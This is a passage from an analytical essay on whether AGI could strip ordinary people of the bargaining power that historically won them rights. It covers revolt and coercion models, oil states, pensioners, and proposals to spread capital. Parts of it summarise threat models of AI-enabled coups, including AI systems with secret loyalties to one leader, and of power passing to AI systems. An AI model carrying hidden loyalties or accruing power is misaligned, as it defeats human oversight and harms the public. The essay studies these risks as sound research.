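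A researcher at the Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, objected that Baker's cases mixed campaigns by allies, such as free Britons who opposed slavery, with campaigns by people seeking something for themselves, such as workers who wanted the vote or biologists who wanted to avoid an epidemic. Only allies can help future generations and animals, so the record of allies is the relevant evidence for those groups. The researcher also thought part of the argument was circular, because if we pick cases in which future generations benefited by accident, we will find that nobody was trying to help them.

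Baker accepted most of this. He said that someone who was hopeful because of what allies had achieved should not lose much hope after reading his work. He was arguing against the simpler claim that the moral circle has grown and will therefore keep growing, and to test that claim he needed to look at all kinds of reform. He also found it revealing that the rich so rarely campaigned for votes for the poor. If sympathy were a strong force when money was at stake, workers should not have needed to threaten revolution so often. But he allowed that the large movement for farm animals may mean their situation is different.

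The objection weakens Baker's forecast more than his history. His cases show that pressure caused much of past moral progress, but they cannot show that allies fail without it, because slaves and workers nearly always exerted some pressure of their own. Animals and future generations are better evidence of what allies achieve without that pressure, and their treatment so far mostly supports him.

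Baker also concludes that, in the distant future, large-scale suffering is more likely to last if it serves powerful people. He therefore thinks anyone who wants to prevent the worst outcomes should worry less about a few sadists on the fringes of society, whom most people would unite to stop, and more about suffering that somebody uses for research, labour or blackmail. He considers the suffering of wild animals less worrying too, because he expects more political support for reducing it than for keeping it. That is doubtful, because hardly anyone tries to stop wild animals from starving, and such suffering could last indefinitely through neglect even if almost nobody profits from it.

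### What people will pay

Two referendums give a rough idea of how much voters will give up for farm animals. In 2018 about 63% of Californian voters supported a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals. Shoppers would pay somewhat more for food, but much of the burden would fall on farmers in other states, who could not vote on it. In 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming that would have raised standards for all farm animals and imported animal products to roughly those of organic farms. Switzerland already had strict rules, so some voters may have thought little more was needed. But the Swiss proposal would also have placed a much larger burden on the people voting on it.

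Moral conviction alone can achieve a great deal when protecting a group requires little sacrifice. It has led many countries to make cruelty to children and pets a crime, although neither group could demand this. When protection requires more sacrifice, conviction has worked best for groups that voters can imagine belonging to, such as disabled children, and where the cost is spread over many taxpayers. It has done much less against industries that sell something people want every day. Britons accepted large losses for decades to suppress the slave trade, but no country has done anything comparable for farm animals.

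## How AI could remove the incentives to share power and wealth

Most living adults, unlike farm animals, have some leverage. Several researchers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people, could remove most of that leverage.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Elites shared power and wealth largely because they needed ordinary people's work, taxes and military service, or feared their resistance.
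2. AGI, with robots for the physical jobs, could do the work and produce the income that states tax.
3. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace most soldiers and police.
4. Elites who controlled these systems would therefore have much less reason to share power and wealth.
5. Without that reason, many of them would share less.

The historical claim is only partly true. Need and fear explain much of the spread of the vote and of mass schooling, but not Britain's long campaign against the slave trade or what American taxpayers spend on disabled children. The claims about machines are forecasts. The conclusion also assumes that law, habit and conviction would not keep elites sharing power and wealth once it stopped serving their interests.

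### The main versions

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, guessed that there was about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live under democracy in a thousand years than today, if people and states still existed. His reason was that democracy has been rare. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred years. Other trends have lasted that long and then reversed, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece. A reader objected that Garfinkel had not counted how often such trends reverse, and that an estimate closer to 50% would be wiser until somebody had. Garfinkel agreed that a count would help.

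He also had a reason to expect a reversal. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that industry gave elites less to fear from voters and more to fear from unrest. If they are right, full automation would undo much of that change. Baker makes a similar forecast but adds that other developments might have the opposite effect.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the problem the "intelligence curse", comparing it to the troubles of rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing their people's work. In their view, powerful organisations look after people who bring in money or can affect their hold on power. A software company gives its programmers free meals because it would otherwise lose them to a competitor. If AI brought in the money instead, neither companies nor states would earn a return on investing in people.

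Drago and Laine argue that a state with no use for educated workers has no reason to pay for schools. This is their answer to the common objection that parents will always want human teachers. Their argument holds for schooling that states provide because they need workers, but voters who want human teachers can still vote to fund them. Drago and Laine also think the economy could serve the aims of the few who own it, such as holding territory or settling Mars. This is their answer to the objection that companies need customers, and customers need wages.

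*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Owners of capital have always depended on workers, and Carvalho thinks AI and humanoid robots could end that dependence. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. He also expects them to withdraw into isolated households maintained by machines and stop feeling that they belong to the same nation as everyone else. If Anderson is right that powerful people correct their moral errors only when others challenge them, this isolation would weaken elites' moral conviction as well as their self-interested reasons to share power and wealth.

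Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that a human elite would stay in charge. They distinguish the influence people use on purpose, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, from the influence they have because institutions can't run without them. A tax office needs clerks and a police force needs officers, and any of them can refuse an order. We hardly notice this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it. Kulveit and colleagues think both kinds would shrink as AI took over more work and decisions, and that much of the power could pass to AI systems rather than to their owners.

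### Revolt would pay more but succeed less often

The revolt model compares T, the elite's share of income, with M, the share that the fighting would destroy, and assumes that every revolt succeeds. To allow for automated police and armies, let p be the chance of success, and suppose that rebels who fail get nothing. The poor then gain from revolt when

p × (1 − M) > 1 − T

Automation could change both sides. If most income comes from machines that few people own, T rises and the poor have less to lose. If the owners or their government also control surveillance and armed drones, p falls.

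If M is 0.4, the poor gain from revolt only if its chance of success is greater than two in three when T is 0.6, one in six when T is 0.9, and one in thirty when T is 0.98. An elite that takes nearly everything therefore has to make revolt almost certain to fail.

To buy off a revolt, the elite has to pay the difference between the two sides of the inequality. The table uses the earlier assumptions that danger returns one year in ten and that the vote halves the elite's share. All the numbers are invented.

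| Elite's share, T | Chance of success, p | Gap to make up | Cost of the vote | Cost of repression | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.20, too much for transfers | 0.30 | 0.35 | Extends the vote |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.50, too much even for the vote | 0.45 | 0.35 | Represses |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Pays transfers |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.02 | Represses |
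| 0.90 | 0.10 | None | 0.45 | 0.02 | Concedes nothing |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.10 | Pays transfers |

The elite extends the vote only in the first row, before automation. After automation, it pays a little, uses force or does nothing. Most rich countries already have the vote, so the question there is whether an elite would take it away. In the first row, doing so would save the elite 0.30 but cost it 0.35 in repression, so it would keep democracy. In the third row, it would save 0.45 and spend only 0.10 on repression, so it would gain by ending democracy.

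The poor could lose most of their bargaining power and still become richer if AI made the economy grow enough. In the third row, they end up with 15% of national income, compared with 40% in the first row before any reform. But if the economy became ten times as large, that 15% would be worth nearly four times as much as the old 40%. Carvalho is less hopeful about growth and thinks output could even shrink if machines displaced people.

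Growth might also make the rich more willing to accept democracy. Boix (2021) argues in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that wealthy people mind taxes less as they grow richer, because each extra pound matters less to them, and that they accept democracy more readily when they can move their wealth out of a government's reach. AI could make wealth easier or harder to move, since an owner can copy software to another country in minutes but can't move a power station or a data centre.

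The chance of a successful revolt might even rise. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) notes that some writers expect autonomous weapons to become widely available outside governments within two decades. An elite might then still need to keep people content, though terrorists could buy the same weapons. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AGI could give the state overwhelming powers of surveillance and control, or strengthen private groups so much that the state loses its authority.

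AI's effect on M is also unclear. An automated factory can keep running while its former workers riot outside, so disorder would destroy less. But the owner might lock the software from abroad, leaving rebels who captured the factory with little to share out.

All this matters less if elites never feared revolt very much. Von Knebel thinks they didn't, partly because countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat, because people can also strike or burn property, as English labourers did when they set fire to hayricks in 1830. Von Knebel gives more weight to armies, arguing that governments extended the vote to men they wanted to fight and to taxpayers they wanted to pay for wars. Automated armies would directly weaken the incentive to give the vote to potential soldiers.

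### From exploitation to neglect

In the coercion inequality, an employer gains from forcing people to work when he saves more on wages than he loses to guarding and poor effort. Better surveillance would lower the cost of guarding, g, and could raise effort, e, by showing overseers who is slacking. Machines that can do the job put a ceiling on F, the value of a free worker's output, because nobody will pay a person more than the machine costs.

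The next table keeps subsistence at 2, and the other numbers are invented too.

| Stage | F | w | e | g | Kept from a hired worker | Kept from a coerced worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| AI can watch workers but not replace them | 10 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4 | 6.8 |
| AI can do the work at a cost of 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| AI can do the work at a cost of 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1 | −1.3 |

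The incentive to force people to work is strongest in the middle rows, when machines can guard people and people's labour is still valuable. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified forecast, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Since high wages are one reason to coerce workers, employers could have the most to gain from taking away workers' freedom while wages are high. The inequality describes only whether coercion is profitable, not whether governments would allow it.

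In the last row, nobody gains from hiring people or forcing them to work. That would remove the motive for slavery and child labour, and someone who lived on income from shares or a secure pension might be freer than any worker today. But an elite with no use for workers would also lose nothing by letting them starve, whereas a slave owner who let his slaves starve lost valuable property. Germany let captured Soviet soldiers starve until it wanted their labour.

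People would also still need land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI-run businesses might outbid them for these, making food and housing unaffordable even in a booming economy. Carvalho compares the worst case to what colonialism did to indigenous societies. The comparison fits because settlers often wanted indigenous people's land more than their labour.

### Losing bargaining power slowly

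In the gradual version, people lose power without anyone setting out to take it. Firms replace staff with machines because machines cost less, and firms that refuse lose business to those that switch. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from wages. Ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them. Each decision may be sensible by itself, and life may improve for years, with less crime and better public services.

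If wages disappeared and the state supported everybody from taxes on AI companies, citizens would still have an income, but they would depend on the state more than ever, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the government. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet basic needs.

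People could resist with their votes and labour while these still gave them influence, but they may not see the need in time. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own job. Employers and students might also speed up the replacement of workers by expecting it. If they think machines will soon do a job, they stop paying for the training, which leaves fewer skilled people to compete with the machines.

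Boix is more optimistic about rich democracies. He thinks elections tend to correct such problems, because politicians have to respond to voters who are losing out if they want to win. Voters could tax the owners of AI before T rose very far. He worries more about poorer countries. If robots make cheap labour irrelevant, companies may move their factories back to the rich countries where their customers live, and poorer countries would lose the growth that has usually helped democracy last.

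Whether voters resist could depend on who loses out first. In 2021 Boix thought the most likely outcome was that AI would replace everyone except highly skilled workers. Those workers would keep their leverage and might side with the owners against everyone else. Carvalho emphasises that AI is automating cognitive tasks, which would threaten lawyers and programmers as well. They have money, votes and experience dealing with governments, so automation might meet stronger opposition if it reached them early.

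### A seizure by a few

A faster route is a coup. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and they identify three dangers:

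- Leaders could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems that were loyal only to them.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people then used and trusted.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that was better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

A coup of this kind would require AI to replace only the people whose refusal could stop it, so it could happen while nearly everyone still had a job. In that case the new rulers would still need workers and taxpayers, and a general strike could hurt them badly. If the coup came after full automation, or if the rulers held on until then, people could no longer put pressure on them by withholding labor or taxes.

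A small group with nearly all the world's wealth could also afford to be generous. If a few of its members each gave up a small share of their wealth, everyone else might live very well, though they would depend on the goodwill of rulers they could not remove. This could happen whether the group took power in a coup or everyone else slowly lost bargaining power, because in both cases someone would still be free to share.

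### Competition that punishes generous states

Competition could take away that freedom too. States worry about falling behind their rivals, and *Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes and colleagues, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) links this pressure, together with technology, to how states organise themselves internally. In the past this pressure often helped ordinary people, as when defeat in the Crimean War pushed Russia to free its serfs.

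AGI could reverse the effect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that automated labour could become the source of a state's economic competitiveness. A government that spent money on people it did not need would then have less for computers and weapons than a government that let them go hungry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests more generally that competition might force societies to automate, whether or not automation made people better off in the long run.

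As an illustration, suppose one country puts everything it can into growth and grows by 20% a year, while its rival spends more on its people and grows by 18%. After 40 years, the first country's economy is nearly twice as large. That might or might not be enough to dominate the more generous country. If defence is much easier than attack, a country can fall behind and stay safe. Generosity would also get cheaper relative to national income. If a decent life for everyone costs 10% of national income today, and the cost stays the same while the economy grows by 20% a year, it will take less than 2% after ten years.

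Democracies have had other advantages in this competition. Von Knebel cites research by Acemoglu and others, which found that income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic. He adds that democracies have fought well and have tended to use information better than dictatorships such as the Soviet Union, whose planners could not keep track of a whole economy. AI might let a dictator keep track of one. But officials who fear a dictator can give false figures to a computer as easily as to a planner, so democracies may keep their advantage in using information for longer than von Knebel expects.

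States might also agree to limit the competition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests AI negotiators could broker deals that human diplomats cannot. For example, two rivals could let their AI systems exchange secrets, agree on terms and then forget everything except the agreement. Competition would be less of a threat if each side could trust the other to keep its promises.

### How far the premises hold

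If owners need workers less, labour's share of national income should fall. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as stable at about 60% for more than a century, but Boix reports that it fell from about 64% in the postwar decades to 58% from the mid-1980s onwards. He also reports that labour's share fell by five percentage points across 59 countries between 1975 and 2013. In American industries that spend heavily on research, it fell from 80% in the mid-1970s to 60% in 2011, while in other industries it did not change.

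Those figures predate the current generation of AI, so they don't measure its effects. They show that labour's share can fall for decades in countries that keep holding elections. They also suggest that earlier technology changed the kind of workers employers needed more than it changed whether they needed workers at all. The share of working-age Americans in routine jobs fell from almost 45% in the mid-1980s to 31% in 2014, but managers and professionals grew from about 28% of the workforce in 1980 to 39% in 2010.

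The argument about AI depends on a stronger claim, that displaced workers will find no new work worth paying them for. A drop in the hiring of young people would be an early warning, but a recession can also cause such a drop, and experienced workers would keep their leverage in the meantime. Business adoption of AI is even weaker evidence, because a company whose whole staff uses AI every day may need that staff as much as before.

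Some evidence points to little or only a mild effect. Von Knebel finds no conclusive evidence that AI has increased inequality, and cites a 2024 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that found no effect on inequality between occupations and even a decrease within them. These findings are only weak evidence about T, which depends on how income is divided between those who own the machines and everyone else. In 2023, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages rather than leave them without work. Carvalho thinks they may have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

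Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, so these states still relied mainly on taxes on people's work and spending. If the corporate share rose towards the share of revenue that oil states get from oil, the claim about taxes would look much stronger.

Security work is further along in one respect, because rich countries stopped relying on mass conscription before modern AI existed. They kept both elections and pensions, so citizens' loss of this one source of leverage was not enough to end either. Von Knebel points out that armies already use automated weaponry, and cites reporting on an AI system that Israel used to select targets in Gaza. Such software helps an army find people to attack, but officers still approve the strikes and pilots still fly the aircraft. Machines would also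 have to be able to hold a city after its garrison refused to fire before they could replace the soldiers whose loyalty a ruler now needs.

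## Whether rights would survive without leverage, and what could protect them

Some governments live on oil revenue and so already need their people less than most governments do. If elites share power and wealth only with people they need, these rentier states should be undemocratic and stingy. Many are undemocratic, but several treat their citizens generously.

### Oil and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, measuring reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of the economy and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. He estimated that fuel exports worth about 45% of national output, as in Nigeria and Kuwait, lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points, after allowing for income, religion and its democracy score five years earlier. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. Farming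 employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers, whereas a government can collect oil revenue with few people's help. We should expect oil and farming to differ in this way if governments share power with people whose work they need.

Ross also looked for reasons why oil would harm democracy. States that relied more on taxing incomes and sales were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated harm by 17%. Oil exporters also spent more on their armies, which accounted for another 6% at most. Most of the effect must therefore have other causes.

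The oil states may have differed from the others before anyone found oil. Ross notes that when he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer distinguishable from chance. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2007) used much longer records to follow ten exporters of oil or minerals, some of them from the early nineteenth century. They checked whether a country became less democratic as its government drew more revenue from these exports. They also compared exporters with similar neighbours. Venezuela and Colombia, for example, had once been a single country, and both were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela discovered oil in 1917. Haber and Menaldo found that dependence on oil or minerals had no general effect on democracy.

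Haber and Menaldo's method requires records from before a country depended on oil, so they had to leave out Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which were major producers before they became independent states. Rulers in those countries have had the least need for their people's taxes. The result is therefore better evidence about established states that gain new wealth, as today's democracies would if AI made them rich.

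New wealth may even help democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that the oil-rich countries of Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning argues that in very unequal countries, oil makes the rich less likely to resist democracy, because poor voters have less reason to tax them if oil pays for schools and pensions. AI could have the same effect if the state received the income from it, but if private owners received that income, poor voters would have more reason to tax them.

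Norway had been a democracy for decades when it struck oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. Ross found no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States, and his estimates imply that an oil discovery does far more damage in a poor country than in a rich one. *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* questions the assumption that oil is generally antidemocratic. Oil may instead help any government that receives it to survive. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, and they could strike if the government cancelled an election. Norway is evidence that a democracy can survive a large income that doesn't come from its people's work, but not that it could survive if their work were worthless.

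### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens make up about a tenth of the population. They get free schooling and health care, and often well-paid government jobs. Migrants do nearly all the work in private firms. Under the kafala sponsorship system, many migrants could not change jobs without their employer's permission, and they usually have to leave the country when they stop working. Qatar relaxed some of these rules between 2018 and 2020, after years of foreign criticism.

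Gulf economies need migrants' work more than citizens' work, yet migrants have fewer rights, so people don't get rights just by being economically needed. Migrants have fewer partly because they have little power to withhold their work, since an employer can easily replace any one of them and the government can deport those who strike. Citizens receive so much mainly because they are members of the political community.

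However, Gulf citizens have some leverage. Their rulers recruit officers and officials from them and have reason to fear their anger. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi government announced about $130 billion of new spending, much of it on housing and jobs. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, this was a transfer to prevent revolt, and a ruler with automated police might not have needed to pay it.

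A ruler can also take membership away. In 2024 Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament, and his government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it by marriage.

### Pensioners

Pensioners in rich democracies have stronger protection than Gulf citizens because they can vote a government out. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that nearly every developed country pays large sums to people whose work has little market value, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. They see no reason in principle why these payments could not continue indefinitely.

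British policy in the 2010s suggests how much votes can matter. From 2011 the government promised to raise the basic state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. From 2016 to 2020 it froze most benefits for people of working age, who were more in demand from employers than pensioners were but much less likely to vote.

But pensioners differ from people whom AI might make unemployable. Workers support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old. Most pensioners have also worked and paid taxes, so voters tend to think pensioners have earned their pensions. Above all, pensioners' votes count only because governments hold elections and accept the results, and a government that stopped doing so would face resistance from workers, officials and soldiers. So although pensioners' success is good evidence about how a democracy divides its money, it is weak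 evidence that democracy would last if nobody could resist its abolition.

### The argument from cheap generosity

People might not need power over the elite if the elite could support them at almost no cost. If output grew a hundredfold while the population stayed the same, paying everyone today's average income would take 1% of output.

The blogger Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* that Americans already redistribute about 2% of their income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects people in a much richer world to redistribute the necessary 1%. The next table shows the cost at different stages of growth.

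| Growth in output | Share needed to pay everyone today's average income | Years to get there at 3% growth | Years to get there at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 23 | 4 |
| 10 times | 10% | 78 | 13 |
| 100 times | 1% | 156 | 25 |

Generosity is expensive in the early years, when many people might already have lost their jobs. Alexander accepts that some workers could have a very bad time before the growth arrives. The cost also depends on the income level. Giving everyone today's average American income would cost roughly 6% of output after hundredfold growth, about six times as much as giving them today's world average.

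Alexander thinks people would be safe even if a few owners captured all the wealth. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he notes that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and argues that if Amodei came to own galaxies, that pledge alone could make everyone else rich. A reader asked what would happen if Amodei broke his pledge, or if all the wealth went to someone else.

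### Would richer people give more?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason to think that great wealth makes people more generous. People soon run out of things they want for themselves, but there is nearly always someone else to help. Suppose an owner values spending *c* dollars a year on himself at ln *c*, and values each dollar he gives away at *a*. An extra dollar spent on himself is worth 1/*c* to him, so he spends on himself until 1/*c* falls to *a*, then gives away the rest. If *a* is one millionth, he spends at most $1 million a year on himself, however rich he becomes. Even someone who cares very little about others would give away nearly everything once he was rich enough.

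Today's billionaires, by contrast, own about $16 trillion and give away only about $50 billion a year, Forethought estimates. That is about 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn each year at a 5% return. Some selfish wants may have no limit. A rich man might want to live for thousands of years or to own more than his rival, and new technology could give him more ways to spend on himself.

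But Alexander's argument doesn't require the rich to become more generous. If owners received all the income of an economy a hundred times as large and still gave away 6%, their gifts would be six times the cost of paying everyone today's average income. The gifts would have to reach people who needed them, however, and much of today's philanthropy goes to universities, museums and research.

Forethought also expects that if most people pursued their own interests, they would become much better off, since trade has made humanity far richer even though few traders were trying to enrich the world. But trade mainly helps people who have something to offer. Owners who cared only about themselves might create digital servants whose lives were bad, or keep animals in worse conditions, because neither the servants nor the animals could refuse to deal with them.

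A few people who cared about such beings could still help them by trading with everyone else. If most owners don't care how digital minds live, and treating them well would cost very little, a minority who do care could pay the owners to do it. Forethought calls this moral trade and thinks it could achieve a great deal even if only a small minority took part. It would work because treating digital minds well would require little sacrifice, and weak convictions can decide a vote for the same reason.

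Moral trade works only if the minority owns something the others want, both sides can enforce the deal, and the others do not resort to threats. Someone who knew that his neighbour cared about animals could threaten to torture some unless the neighbour paid him. The most compassionate people would then be the easiest to extort money from, and animals could suffer more than if nobody had cared.

### Why the number of powerful people matters

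Alexander's argument needs at least one generous person among those who hold the wealth. Let p be the share of people who would use great wealth to support everyone else, and N the number of people who end up with such wealth. If we could treat them as a random sample, the chance that at least one of them is generous would be

1 − (1 − p)^N

If one person in a thousand is generous enough, the chance that at least one powerholder is generous enough is about 1% with ten powerholders, 63% with a thousand and almost 100% with ten thousand. Forethought treats the concentration of power as a major obstacle to a good future because having fewer powerholders makes it less likely that any of them holds the right moral views.

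A group's variety matters as well as its size. Ten officers who planned a coup together would probably have similar backgrounds and beliefs, so if one was ruthless, the others probably would be too. The formula would then overstate the chance of finding a generous officer among them.

The same formula gives the chance that at least one powerholder is malicious. A larger group is safer only if its members can stop one another from doing serious harm. For example, ten thousand rich people might be safer than ten if they live under a common law, but might not be if they have private drone armies.

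### Why generosity might fail

Competition could make owners less generous than they want to be, as it could with states. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that some owners might want to plunder everyone else, and that owners who wanted to protect those people would be at a disadvantage because of their scruples.

Paying everyone today's average income would also not guarantee today's standard of living, because AI-run businesses might bid up the price of land and energy. How serious this is depends on the share of the world's income that goes to owners of natural resources. Trammell and Patel put that share at about 5% in their December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*. If it stayed at 5% while output grew a hundredfold, rents would rise about a hundredfold too. But people could keep the land and energy they use now for at most 5% of output, because all the world's natural resources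 together would earn only that much. Today's standard of living would then cost about 6% of output in total, instead of the 1% it would cost if rents hadn't risen.

That is still cheap, but Trammell and Patel expect the share to rise towards 100% once solar panels and robot factories have filled most of the available space. Keeping land for people could then mean giving up a large part of total output, and an owner would have to care about people a great deal to do that.

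Owners might also be indifferent or malicious. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten thought that one donor would be enough, and that even a vain billionaire might want to be remembered as the person who made everyone rich. Others thought the rich would share only if someone forced them to, which they believed was how it had usually happened. One noted that workers today can withdraw their labour if the offer is too low. If everyone's income came from the state, a government could halve the payments to people who held the wrong political views, and they would have nothing to withhold.

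The deepest problem is again commitment, because people could do nothing if the generosity stopped. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who cooperate with one another only if each gives money to the rest of the population. This could last for a long time, but a quarrel or a new bargain among the owners could end it. They know of nobody who proposes to rely on it. Drago and Laine likewise argue in The Intelligence Curse that people shouldn't trust an arrangement in which they have no power. Alexander regards coups and rule by a few tech owners as serious dangers. He argues mainly that well-off people needn't fear becoming poor, but a person can be rich without having any rights.

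### Would law and democracy last?

Institutions can outlive the reasons people had for creating them. Trammell and Ho use taxes as an example. If one rich citizen refuses to pay, courts funded by the others' taxes make him pay, and the others pay partly because the courts would do the same to them. Such a system doesn't depend on anyone's labour, and it can continue as long as most people expect it to.

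Trammell and Patel think redistribution might even become easier if democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to give them a reason to work hard and start companies, but that would no longer be necessary if machines did the work. Voters also tend to think people deserve their wages more than inherited wealth, so they might accept higher taxes once most income came from inheritance.

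The American South shows that people can lose a right in practice while it remains in law. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 prohibited states from denying the vote on grounds of race, and Black men voted in large numbers while federal troops protected them. After the troops withdrew in 1877, white southerners regained control through violence and fraud, and the states later added poll taxes and literacy tests. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The amendment was still in force and planters still needed Black workers, but neither protected these voters once the federal government stopped enforcing their rights. The amendment still mattered later, because it gave Congress the authority to pass the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

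### Who would own the machines?

People who lost their wages could live on income from capital if they owned enough of it. Trammell and Patel explain why ownership would matter more after AGI than it does now. A carpenter with one pair of hands has little use for a second hammer. Similarly, as owners accumulate machines, each additional machine earns less and workers become more valuable. This has helped keep the owners' share of income in developed countries between 20% and 40%. If robots could do all the work, additional machines would stay useful no matter how many there were, and the owners' share would approach 100%.

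Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the United States:

| What people have | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | Well over 0.9 |

If all income came from capital, and everyone's wealth earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest national Gini coefficient for income on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But returns would probably differ. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house is of little use to an automated economy. Rich people also tend to save more and can invest in private companies that small investors cannot buy into. These companies'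 share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

Alexander is more hopeful about small investors. He calculates that $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million if the economy grew a hundredfold. But 42% of Americans own no shares, and the calculation assumes that public companies would grow as fast as the economy. If much of the growth went to new private companies instead, small investors would get less.

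Other writers have questioned how Trammell and Patel reach their forecast. The economist Brian Albrecht discusses their claims about labour's share and capital taxes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He complains that it is hard to keep track of the separate assumptions, such as how easily machines replace workers and who ultimately pays a tax. Zvi writes in *Dos Capital* that key assumptions in such debates often go unstated and are sometimes false. The figures on who owns capital today are much more certain than the forecast of what would happen after full automation.

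Ownership also depends on the law. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that if the present political order lasts, citizens can vote themselves an income and won't need shares, and if it doesn't, they have no reason to expect anyone to respect their property. The second claim is too strong, because governments have often protected property without letting most people vote. In 1833, when few Britons had the vote, Parliament compensated the slave owners. But governments don't protect all owners equally. Nazi Germany took the property of Jews but let most of the country's industrialists keep theirs. Small shareholders with no political power might therefore lose their shares even if the largest owners kept theirs.

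### Spreading the ownership of capital

One remedy is to give everyone a share of the capital before wages disappear. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens:

- Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash, and citizens have no control over the capital except through their votes.
- With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and distributes the dividends. It keeps receiving dividends even if the companies move abroad.
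- Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves, though the law might stop them from selling.
- In the most extreme version, each citizen also gets a device that can shut down some of the machines.

These proposals try to recreate the leverage workers had. The shutdown device would be equivalent to a strike, although Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if badly designed. The main weakness of all the proposals is enforcement. A ruler with a loyal robot army could cancel the shares and probably seize the devices before anyone used them.

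Paying for these schemes would also be difficult. Trammell and Patel think only a high, progressive tax on capital could limit inequality, and that most countries would have to adopt it together, because owners could avoid it by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and, when one raises its tax, puts all his new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, it takes about a decade before he has twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At 100%, it takes less than a year, so a tax haven could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

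### AI that keeps people useful

Drago and Laine want companies to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and to spread control of AI as widely as possible. They hope ordinary people could then still earn a living and start businesses that compete with the powerful. This remedy relies on economic interest, because elites would keep investing in people who were still useful to them.

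They support it with an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm whole armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. If AI were as widely available as iron, it might have a similar effect.

The main weakness is that helpful AI may not stay helpful for long. In chess, a strong player working with a computer could once beat a computer playing alone, but the programs improved until the human had little to add. Any company that kept people on after AI reached that point would lose business to one that didn't. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep human labour necessary forever is hopeless. They suggest people could instead keep some power to disrupt the economy, enough to demand a say in the laws. That would preserve the threat of revolt,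 but it might also give a terrorist the means to kill thousands of people.

### Limits on automated force

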